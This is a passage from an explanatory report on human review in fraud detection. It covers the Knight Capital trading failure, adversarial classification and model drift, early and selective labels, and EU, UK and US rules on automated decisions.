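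British banks can wait much longer. Since 30 October 2024, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer has been able to delay a payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and is liable for any resulting interest or charges.

Four days is long enough to ring a customer several times or consult the police. The team in the queue example would have to be overloaded for about 20 days straight before new alerts waited that long. Staffing is therefore a less urgent problem in Britain than in Brazil, but an honest payer can suffer more. If a house purchase falls through because the deposit arrived late, compensation for charges does little to make up for the loss.

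The value of a longer window depends on what the bank does with it. If a six-minute check is enough, the payment spends most of a four-day delay waiting in a queue. Persuading a victim who has been coached by the fraudster may take longer. A bank could find out by recording, for each held payment, how long it waited, how much of that time staff spent on it, and whether it was legitimate.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

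In stock trading, software sends orders so quickly that people can't review each one, but they can set limits in advance and stop the system if something goes wrong. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after failing to do either properly, according to an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

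According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight was installing new software on eight servers, and a technician missed one, which still contained an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched the old program on. Knight had also moved the function that signalled to the old program when an order was complete, and had never retested the old program after the move.

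When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and began sending new orders to the market without stopping. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of the fault.

Staff had a chance to prevent it before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning the old program, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

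Senior staff noticed the unusual positions at the opening, but their monitoring tool relied entirely on people watching it. It didn't show the limits that applied, couldn't stop orders, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no written procedures for responding to such an incident. The technology team tried to find the fault while the system was still trading, and at one point removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began running the old program too.

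Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013). It already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the system that failed.

The account where the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. If those positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the $2 million limit in about a second. No reviewer could have reacted that quickly, but software enforcing the limit could have stopped the orders almost immediately.

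A bank could set a similar limit on its fraud software, such as turning off automatic blocking once the software has blocked more than 100 payments in an hour. In PixSim's main runs, the software blocked about two honest payments a day, so blocked honest payments alone would almost never trigger the limit. With the weakest scores, it blocked nearly 900 honest payments an hour, and the limit would have stopped it within minutes. The manager would have to decide beforehand whether payments should then go through unchecked or wait for an analyst.

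## Does an opponent who adapts strengthen the case for human reviewers?

Unlike Knight's software, fraud systems have opponents who try to make them fail and who change their behaviour once a defence starts to work. This seems a good reason to involve people, who can think about what is new, whereas software learns from the past. The evidence for involving them is stronger for staff who investigate new kinds of fraud, label cases and change the system than for analysts who only approve or refuse single orders.

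### A game with three moves

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes the contest between a defender and an adversary as a game. First, the defender trains a classifier on past cases and uses it, assuming nobody will react. Then the adversary alters some fraudulent cases so that the classifier accepts them. Finally, the defender works out which alterations were worth making and changes the classifier to account for them.

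Alterations cost money or effort. The adversary therefore changes a case $x$ into $x'$ only if

$$W(x,x') < U_A(\text{missed}) - U_A(\text{caught}),$$

where $W$ is the cost of the change and $U_A$ is what the adversary gets from each outcome.

Suppose a gang places 100 fraudulent orders and makes $100 from each one that a shop approves. The shop's model refuses 80 of them. Disguising an order so that the model approves it would cost the gang $30 for 50 of those 80, and $150 for the other 30. The gang disguises the 50, which leaves it $70 better off on each, and leaves the other 30 as they are. The model now catches 30 frauds instead of 80. The model hasn't changed, so a test on last year's orders would still show it catching 80% of fraud.

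The shop can respond by refusing every order that looks like the disguised ones, but some honest orders will look the same. At the merchant's estimated costs, catching the 50 frauds saves $15,000 and each honest order refused costs $80, so the response saves money if the shop refuses no more than 187 honest orders. If the shop could instead raise the cost of the disguise above $100, the gang would have no reason to use it.

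Dalvi and colleagues tested their version of the game on 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate ones. The pay-offs below exclude the cost of the spammer's changes.

| Outcome | Defender | Spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate message delivered | +1 | 0 |
| Legitimate message blocked | −10, −100 or −1,000 | 0 |
| Spam blocked | +1 | 0 |
| Spam delivered | −1 | +20 |

In the simplest version, every change to a message counted equally against the spammer, who would make up to about 20 changes to get one message through. With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the original filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages. After the spammer adapted, it missed all 481. A filter designed to account for the changes missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages, while the original filter had blocked two.

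A real defender would probably recover less, because the defender in the experiment knew the spammer's costs and options exactly, and the spammer didn't expect a response. When the game continued, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Once spammers stopped using a trick, it disappeared from the newest data, so the next filter no longer treated it as a sign of spam.

Dalvi and colleagues concluded that such classifiers "will always require regular human intervention", because adversaries are resourceful and unpredictable. That may be right, but they didn't test it, since no people took part in the game.

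### How quickly does a fraud model go out of date?

Drift occurs when the patterns a model learned from change over time. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* distinguishes adversarial drift, in which fraudsters react to the defence, from natural drift, in which honest customers change their habits. With either kind, a model's accuracy on past data can overstate its future accuracy. Adversarial drift is harder to plan for because it depends on the model itself, and fraudsters will respond to a new model by changing their behaviour again.

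Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, measured the decline at Mastercard. They trained a model on two months of one bank's card transactions, then tracked its performance over six later months without retraining it. Between the first and last of those six months, the share of fraud it detected, by value, fell by 55.6%. A model that at first caught $60 of every $100 of fraud would have caught about $27 by the end. False positives tripled. On a second dataset, which covered accounts instead of transactions, detection fell by 32.4% and false positives rose by 173%.

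Adapting fraudsters can't explain all of this. When a fraudster evades the model, the result is a missed fraud rather than a wrongly flagged customer, so the extra false positives probably came mostly from changes in how honest customers spend. Many companies also retrain their models much more often. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system whose classifier is updated at the end of each day.

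A fraud model's precision can also change sharply from one month to the next. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how precise eBay's existing model would be if it caught 80% of fraud by value. About 61% of the money it blocked would have been fraudulent in April 2026, but only 19% in May. For every $100 of fraud stopped, the model would have blocked $63 of honest payments in April and $419 in May. Precision also falls when there is less fraud, so the model may not have deteriorated as much as these figures suggest.

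### Can people spot a new fraud first?

An analyst who sees three odd orders with something in common can suspect a new scheme straight away, whereas a model usually needs many confirmed examples. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, investigators write if-then rules against new frauds and remove rules that flag too many honest customers. But the classifier changes only when someone retrains it on cases with known outcomes. *The accuracy versus interpretability trade-off in fraud detection model* (Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade and colleagues, 2021), a review of fraud control in banks, also describes monitoring for fast-changing patterns as usually manual.

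One reply is that software can now adapt very quickly. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system at Amazon that combines scores from several risk models and adjusts their weights automatically as the outcomes of orders become known. In simplified form, each update is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + aK(z-y).$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $z$ is 1 if the order was fraudulent and 0 if it was honest, and $y$ is the system's estimate of the chance of fraud. $K$ determines how far each weight moves, and $a$ can give recent orders more influence. If the system gave an order a 10% chance of fraud, the gap $z-y$ is 0.9 if the order turns out to be fraudulent, which produces a large correction, but only −0.1 if it was honest.

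In a simulated test, a reliable signal suddenly became useless and a useless one became reliable. Errors jumped at first, but the adaptive versions recovered while a fixed one didn't. The version that discounted older data recovered faster. Butler and colleagues also report lower fraud losses in live use, but they show this only on a chart without numbers.

The system can't update its weights until it receives $z$, however quickly it can calculate the update. The researchers acknowledge that some orders recorded as fraud aren't fraudulent, and those push the weights in the wrong direction. Discounting old data could also be risky, since old tricks became useful again in the spam game. A written rule or an analyst who remembers older schemes could catch one that no longer appears in the recent data.

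Analysts can also miss a new scheme, because they see only the cases that reach them. Suppose a scheme produces 40 orders a day and 5% fall in the review band. A team of three analysts would see only two of the orders, and might not realise they were connected. Software can compare all 40. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* suggests grouping similar cases into one investigation, which would make the connection easier to see.

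None of these works measures how long people and software each take to notice the same new scheme. People and software may well do best together, with software finding an unusual cluster of orders and an investigator working out whether it comes from a gang or a popular sale.

### Labels that arrive before the chargebacks

A label records whether a case was fraudulent. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), fraud labels arrive 30 to 180 days after the decision. Many drift detectors are triggered by a rise in the model's error rate, so they can't work as designed until the labels arrive. An investigator who calls the cardholder may be able to supply a label the same day.

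Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how much these early labels help, using more than 75 million real card transactions. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that the other outcomes arrived after a week. They joined transactions from two non-consecutive months to create a sudden change, and measured what share of the 100 cards was fraudulent before and after the join.

For a model trained only on the late labels, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 12.5%. The researchers then trained a second model only on investigators' labels and averaged the two models' scores, which reduced the fall to 7.7%. From a starting point of 40 fraudulent cards in every 100 checked, these falls would leave about 35 and 37. The second model had to be separate because investigators label so few transactions that the older transactions would outweigh them in a single model.

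The experiment gave the model the recorded outcome of each transaction that investigators would have checked, which assumes that investigators never make mistakes. The merchant's analysts, who missed about half of the fraud they reviewed, would have given the model many wrong labels. But early labels could be more useful to a company that waits months, rather than a week, for chargebacks.

Kadam (2024), in *Enhancing Financial Fraud Detection with Human-in-the-Loop Feedback and Feedback Propagation*, reports larger benefits from experts' labels at Vesta, a payments company. Experts labelled 3,457 of 1.25 million transactions and added more labels between rounds of testing. The labels raised the AUC by an average of 7.24% across 17 types of model.

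Software then spread the experts' fraud scores to transactions that shared details such as a phone number, which added another 2.19%. If an expert gives a transaction the maximum score of 100, a connected one receives

$$100 \times \frac{\text{strength of the connection}}{\text{maximum strength}} \times \text{similarity}.$$

A transaction with a connection of half the maximum strength and a similarity of 0.8 gets 40 points. This lets a few labels cover many transactions, but it also spreads mistakes. If the expert's label was wrong, an honest relative who shares the phone number also gets 40 points.

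Kadam's gains are hard to apply to a working fraud team. Some models had an AUC below 0.5 both before and after feedback, which is worse than random guessing and suggests a problem with the models or the test. Between rounds, the experts labelled equal numbers of fraudulent and honest transactions, but a team facing a new fraud doesn't know in advance which transactions are fraudulent. The study also didn't test whether the same number of labels from another source would have helped as much.

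Another weakness of reviewers' labels is that they cover only the cases the system sends for review. In the card experiment, the model trained only on investigators' labels was good at identifying the riskiest cards, but it was the worst model tested at ranking transactions as a whole. A standard correction, which gives more weight to under-represented kinds of cases, didn't help. The system had selected cases because they looked fraudulent, so the correction reduced the influence of the cases most likely to be fraud.

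*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its estimated chance of fraud. If three claims have estimates of 60%, 30% and 10%, the insurer would investigate the third one time in ten instead of never. Some investigations would find less fraud, but the insurer could discover that its estimates were wrong.

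Software can also produce early labels. *Mind the gap* describes systems at Meta that use signals from shortly after a transaction as provisional labels for customers who won't pay. Revenue rose by a statistically significant amount in a live test. Non-payment isn't the same as fraud, but a company could compare these labels with its analysts' verdicts before assuming it needs people to provide early labels.

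### What would a blocked payment have turned out to be?

A blocked payment never leads to a chargeback because there is no charge to dispute. Wei (2020) describes this as a selective labels problem in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*.

This can affect much of the data. Qu and colleagues had labels for 2.06 million approved eBay payments but none for 3.91 million blocked ones. If the old system wrongly blocked a certain type of honest customer, a new model trained on its approvals would have few examples showing that these customers were honest, and might keep blocking them long after the fraud they resembled had ended.

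Qu and colleagues tried to learn from the blocked payments by having a language model write a scoring rule for them. The rule relied mainly on the newest fraud model's score and the type of buyer. With 80% of fraud by value caught, precision over the next four months was about 55%, compared with 50% for a similar system trained only on labelled payments. But the rule still used another model's score in place of a missing outcome, and blocked payments in the test months had no outcomes to check it against.

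A more direct solution is a control group, in which the merchant approves a random sample of the orders it would normally refuse. The merchant automatically refused 3.2% of orders, or 32,000 in every million. Suppose it approved 1% of those, or 320 orders, each worth $100, and 60% turned out to be fraudulent. The 192 frauds would cost $57,600, but the merchant would avoid $10,240 of harm from refusing the 128 honest customers. The experiment would cost about $47,000, or $148 per approved order.

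In return, the shop would learn the fraud rate among its refused orders to within about five percentage points. If that rate was clearly below the 21% break-even point, the shop would be losing money by refusing these orders and should raise its threshold.

Having analysts review the refused orders would be cheaper, but the shop would learn only what the analysts think, not whether the orders were fraudulent. A bank that suspects a stolen card can do better by asking the cardholder about the payment before any money leaves. An automatic message can often do this, so a person isn't always needed. Neither a person nor a message is reliable for authorised scams, because a deceived customer will usually confirm that the payment is genuine.

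### Are inconsistent reviewers harder to beat?

The adversary in Dalvi and colleagues' model knows exactly how the classifier will treat each case. A fraudster would find it harder to predict a decision that could fall to any of several analysts who often disagree, as the merchant's analysts did in the first experiment. This uncertainty could discourage fraudsters, but only if it reduces what they expect to gain.

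In the earlier example, a successful fraud was worth $100 and a disguise cost $30. If the shop always accepts the disguised order, the gang makes $70. If analysts refuse half of such orders at random, the gang still makes $20 on average. The analysts would have to refuse more than 70% to make the disguise unprofitable, and if they did so at random, they would also refuse more than 70% of the honest orders that looked the same.

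Random verdicts can help a persistent fraudster. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of approval, a fraudster who tries three times has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once. Under a consistent rule, three identical attempts all get the same answer.

Inconsistency is therefore a poor reason to employ reviewers. A company can be unpredictable in a less harmful way by having software choose some cases at random for a careful check, then judging them all by the same standard. These checks also supply labels for cases that analysts wouldn't normally see.

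### Who notices that the system is failing?

A fraud model will keep running even when its whole approach has stopped working, so someone needs the power to halt it. That power is useful only if the person learns of the failure in time. In the Mastercard study, standard monitoring methods didn't detect the model's decline until the fifth or sixth month of the test.

Sethi and colleagues' own method, PRODEM, trains a second model to predict the first one's errors. It flagged a problem in the fourth month, but its estimates of the problem's size were inaccurate. On the transaction data, it estimated that detection had fallen by 34.1%, when the true fall was 55.6%. On the account data, it estimated a fall of 51.3%, when the true fall was 32.4%.

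Managers may also see accuracy figures that are too high. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes a common method that estimates a model's accuracy from the model's own confidence. This works only while a score of 80% still means an 80% chance of fraud. When drift makes the scores unreliable, the method typically overestimates the model's accuracy.

Reviewers can provide an earlier warning. If they check 200 orders a day and 15% are normally fraudulent, they should find about 30 frauds a day, and between 20 and 40 on most days. A day with 10 or 60 would stand out. But the company wouldn't detect a new scheme this way if its orders scored below the review band, so it would also need random audits like Deng's.

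Even with a good warning, it is hard to decide how to respond. The eBay figures show how much results can vary in a month, so a manager who stops the system after every bad result will sometimes stop one that is working. A fixed limit can halt software within minutes when something has clearly gone wrong. People are more useful in doubtful cases, where someone must investigate the cause before choosing between a new rule, a different threshold and a full stop.

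### Opponents can use up reviewers' time

Human review also gives opponents a new target, the analysts' time. Dalvi and colleagues note that some adversaries may want a classifier to produce false positives. If each false positive goes to an analyst, an opponent who causes many of them leaves analysts less time for real fraud, without having to deceive anyone.

Suppose a team can review 50 alerts an hour and normally receives 45. If an opponent triggers another 50 an hour, the team can review only 50 of the 95. Unless the analysts can tell which alerts matter, they will miss nearly half of the ones they would normally have checked. The quality of their reviews may also fall. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that investigators might ignore further alerts after too many false ones.

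A surge of ordinary fraud can have a similar effect. In PixSim, five times as much fraud overwhelmed the same six analysts. Grouping related alerts would help because one investigation could then settle many cases.

### A trial against someone who fights back

There is still no good evidence on how reviewers perform against a live opponent who adapts to them. The merchant experiments used past orders, so the fraudsters couldn't respond to the analysts. The card-fraud study created its sudden change by joining two months of old data, not by having an opponent react to the new defence.

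Randomly dividing one shop's orders between software alone and software with analysts wouldn't fully separate the effects of the two defences. The same fraudsters would encounter both, and their reaction to one could change the results for the other. A payment company could separate the effects better by assigning whole shops to one defence or the other for several months, but it would need many shops because fraud varies so much between businesses and from month to month.

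A cheaper trial could use paid testers and dummy accounts. As in Dalvi and colleagues' game, testers would earn money for each fraudulent order that got through and pay for each change they made. Half would face software that the company retrained between rounds, and the other half would face the same software plus analysts who could also write new rules. The test would have to include honest orders, or the analysts could win by refusing everything.

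The company would record how much fraud each defence let through in each round, how many legitimate orders it refused, and how long it took to recover after the testers changed their approach. Testers would have less experience than professional fraudsters and less at stake, but they could respond to what the analysts did.

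## What does the law require of human review?

The law sometimes requires human review, so a company can't decide where to use reviewers from test results alone. Suppose an online shop's software refuses a customer's €100 order because its fraud score is too high, and a bank closes another customer's account after software flags it as a likely mule account. These customers' rights depend on where they live, how badly the decision affects them, and whether a person took part in it.

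### Two customers under Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal effects on someone or affect them to a similar degree. In SCHUFA (*Case C‑634/21*, 2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that this is a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

Software may still decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. The person must then be able to get human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

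Closing an account ends a contract and can leave someone with nowhere to receive wages, so it very probably meets the test. It is less clear whether refusing an order does. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a serious decision, but a shopper who can pay with another card loses much less. Refusing a rent payment might meet the test even if refusing a payment for shoes doesn't.

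The preamble also mentions fraud monitoring as a purpose for which a law may authorise automated decisions. A bank can rely on this only if an EU or national law authorises such decisions and includes safeguards.

Article 22 doesn't apply if an analyst genuinely makes the decision. At the anonymous merchant, software refused an order scoring 650, while an order scoring 600 went to an analyst, who typically spent less than a minute on it. If both orders were refused, and both refusals were serious enough to meet Article 22's threshold, then oddly only the first customer could use Article 22 to demand human review, because an analyst had already reviewed the second order.

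### When is a score already a decision?

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. She asked how the agency had calculated her score. It described its methods in broad terms but kept the details secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

The CJEU disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU also worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing, while the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

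The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores. If a shop refuses every order above a fixed score, the company's score determines the outcome. The argument is weaker if the shop's analysts treat the score as one factor among many and often depart from it.

The judgment doesn't give a percentage at which reliance becomes "strong". It also concerned two separate companies. A bank that scores its own customers also makes the final decision, so the gap that worried the court doesn't arise in the same way. But a bank whose analysts confirm nearly every flag would still have trouble showing that the analysts, rather than the software, made the decisions.

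### What must the company explain?

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court assumed that the rules on automated decisions applied, which suggests that they can cover a refusal even when the sum is small.

The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand them. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The main purpose of the explanation is to let people contest the decision.

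For the refused order, such an explanation might be that the shop would have approved it if the delivery address had matched the card's billing address. An honest customer could then reply that the order was a gift, but a thief could use the explanation to get the next order approved.

According to the CJEU's summary of the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't set a general rule that exempts trade secrets from disclosure. This compromise is workable for a closed account, but few people will take a dispute over a €100 order to a regulator.

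The bank may also withhold details because money-laundering laws restrict what it can tell customers about reports to the authorities. The customer with the closed account may therefore get a vaguer explanation than the shopper, despite having more to lose.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a ban with limited exceptions. An early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, dropped that change. EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

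The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes a later draft that kept the ban but made one exception easier to use. Under it, an automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would help the shop, which employs analysts and might otherwise have to explain why none of them looked at the order.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament were to begin once the Parliament had agreed its own position. In the meantime, the existing Article 22 continues to apply.

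### The AI Act treats fraud and credit differently

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on systems used for purposes it lists as high-risk. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the system's output, overrule it and stop the system.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, but expressly excludes AI used to detect financial fraud. Suppose a bank's software turns down two honest loan applicants, one because it predicts they won't repay and the other because it suspects a stolen identity. Article 14's human oversight requirement covers the credit assessment but not the fraud check. Closing an account for suspected money laundering isn't on the list either.

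Benefit agencies don't get the same exception. The list covers systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. A system like Amsterdam's Smart Check would therefore probably count as high-risk, while the merchant's fraud model wouldn't.

None of these duties apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These are the dates in the agreement covered by Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Article 14 will then require that overseers can overrule a system, but this doesn't guarantee that they'll do so in the right cases.

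### Britain allows the decision but requires a way to challenge it

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but has since replaced Article 22. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to a right to challenge decisions, with safeguards (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*).

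A British bank can generally let software close an account without first finding a legal exception that applies. It must still tell the customer about the decision, let them respond, and give them a way to get human intervention and contest the outcome. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* explains that the rules remain stricter for sensitive information such as health data. These stricter rules matter more for a disability benefit claim than for a card payment.

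Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, these safeguards apply only to significant decisions made with "no meaningful human involvement". They still apply if an analyst approves every refusal without reading it. The Act also requires anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which includes most fraud scoring of individuals.

The Act sets no minimum time for a review and no rate at which reviewers must disagree with the software. The ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026. *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI*, a Chambers article on recruitment, puts the test in practical terms: a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

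By that test, an analyst who can release an order before the shop cancels it is probably meaningfully involved, even if the review is short. An analyst who reads the file the day after the bank has closed the account is not meaningfully involved in that decision, but could still handle the customer's challenge. The test is evidently hard to apply, since the ICO (2026) cites evidence in a draft impact assessment that organisations are inconsistent about what they treat as meaningful involvement.

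### What changed for American banks in 2026?

The US has no general federal counterpart to Article 22. Banks instead follow rules for particular activities and guidance from their supervisors on managing the risk that a model is wrong.

On 17 April 2026 three federal agencies replaced that guidance, which dated from 2011. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms. The new guidance covers the testing, validation and monitoring of models and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank for not complying with it. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

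Whether the guidance applies to the closed account depends on what raised the alert. It covers statistical models that learned from past cases, but generally not fixed rules, such as one that flags repeated cash deposits just below a threshold, because it excludes rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover a language-model agent like the one FIS sells to American banks. FIS requires an analyst to confirm each outcome, though this guidance doesn't require it to.

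The agencies said they would soon ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including AI agents. Until they publish more, guidance on model risk is least specific for the newest tools for investigating alerts.

The withdrawal of the 2021 statement didn't remove the separate duty to report suspicious activity. A bank must file a report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of sufficient size involves certain crimes. Federal rules have long given banks 30 days from first detecting the facts, or 60 if they can't identify a suspect, which is ample time for a person to investigate. The law forbids the bank from telling the customer about the report, so the customer can't contest it, although they can complain about the closed account.

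### Why require a person who may be no more accurate?

Suppose a bank's software and its reviewers would each wrongly close 20 of every 1,000 accounts they examined. Paying the reviewers would not improve accuracy, but a customer whose account was wrongly closed would still need someone who would listen when they explained that the payments from strangers were for second-hand phones, and who could reopen the account.

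The case for review as accountability is that an organisation that can seriously harm someone should have to give reasons, hear the reply and be answerable for the result. This argument would still hold if the software were slightly more accurate than the reviewers, but it weakens as that gap grows, because the reviewers' extra errors also harm people.

Scholars disagree about when a decision should require human judgement. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites Binns's view that justice for individuals requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics or context. It also cites Huq, who doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. The two views are compatible if closing a customer's account requires a human decision and refusing a €100 order doesn't.

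Accountability also favours reviews in which the analyst hears from the customer and gives them reasons. An analyst who refuses an order in under a minute does neither, though the review may still prevent mistakes.

### Review before the decision, appeal after it

A review before the decision can prevent harm to people who would never complain. An appeal helps only those who know they can ask for one and have the time to pursue it. Green adds that an appeal comes after the harm has begun and can be slow, which matters a great deal if the customer needs money in the closed account for next week's rent.

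But an appeal has the advantage of letting the customer supply new evidence. Suppose the merchant's software refuses 32,000 orders of $100 each, of which 12,800 are honest, the same proportion as in the earlier control-group example. If analysts reviewed all 32,000 first, with the same error rates as in the review band, they would release about 11,300 honest orders and 9,700 fraudulent ones. At the merchant's estimated costs, releasing the honest orders would save about $0.9 million, and releasing the fraudulent ones would cost about $2.9 million.

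Now suppose that one in 20 of the honest customers appeals instead, and that all who appeal can prove who they are. The shop approves their 640 orders and releases few fraudulent ones, because a thief would find it harder to supply the same proof. The appeal is much better for the shop and for the customers who use it, but the other 12,160 honest customers (95%) are still refused.

The first calculation applies the analysts' error rates to riskier orders than the ones used to measure those rates, and the second uses an invented appeal rate. A shop could measure its own appeal rate by counting how many refused customers ask for a review, and it could also count how many of those customers turn out to be honest.

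The same appeal process wouldn't work for everyone. Many mules could pass an identity check because the account is theirs, so the bank would have to examine where the money came from. Victims of authorised scams would also pass, and might use the appeal to insist that the bank send their money to the scammer.

### Can a reviewer make a bad system look safe?

Green objects that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He argues that they all assume people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that the evidence doesn't support this.

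The reviewer's presence then makes it easier to adopt a system that shouldn't be in use. Green points out that agencies contradict themselves when they defend these systems. They adopt an algorithm because it is supposed to judge better than their staff, then reassure critics that the same staff will correct it.

Human oversight also gives managers someone to blame. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a facial-recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the greater responsibility lay with those who chose to use the system.

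A bank's managers set the threshold, buy the model and decide how many analysts to employ. If the bank wrongly closes an account, it could likewise blame the analyst who confirmed the alert, even if that analyst had 60 other alerts to clear that day.

Michigan's experience partly supports Green, because staff who accepted the same faulty wage calculation as the software couldn't correct it. But the later evidence is less bleak than his summary. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI. Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Since oversight can work, it would be wrong to dismiss it altogether, but a law is too weak if it requires oversight without any test of whether it works in the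 case at hand.

The accountability argument for human review doesn't depend on reviewers being more accurate. Green would answer that even perfect reviewers can make an unjust system look legitimate and shift blame away from its owners. The GDPR addresses part of this problem by requiring the organisation that controls the data to comply and to be able to show that it did. A bank therefore can't meet those duties by blaming an analyst, although it can still discipline one.

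### How to test whether review works

Green would still allow human oversight, but he wants an agency to show, before using a system, that it is suitable and that its reviewers can do what the agency says they will. The agency would first rule out uses that would be unacceptable even with an accurate algorithm and reliable oversight, such as facial recognition by police. For other uses, it would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the algorithm is reliable and the decision needs little discretion, software should do most of the work. The refused order might be such a case. Deciding whether someone knowingly lent their account to criminals takes more judgement, so a person should have a larger role.

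The agency would then run experiments, first with members of the public to find obvious problems cheaply, and then with the professionals who will do the job. One promising method is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the algorithm's output. A fraud team could try this by initially hiding the score on a random half of its alerts.

Testing would continue after the launch, and the choice of measure matters. Good reviewers of an accurate model should agree with it most of the time, yet some of the guidance that Green reviewed treats too much agreement as a sign that the software is really deciding.

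A bank could learn more by slipping 200 old alerts with known outcomes into the queue, 30 involving fraudsters and 170 involving honest customers. A reviewer who clears 60% of alerts at random will clear about 102 honest customers and 18 fraudsters. A good reviewer might clear 117 honest customers and three fraudsters. Both overrule the software 120 times, so the bank would need to check their decisions against the known outcomes, rather than compare override rates, to tell them apart.

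Green's last requirement is public approval. He gives the example of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want and get the city council's consent. A private bank has no equivalent vote, and publishing its thresholds would help fraudsters. The bank could still publish how many accounts it closed, how many customers appealed, how long they waited and how many got their accounts back.
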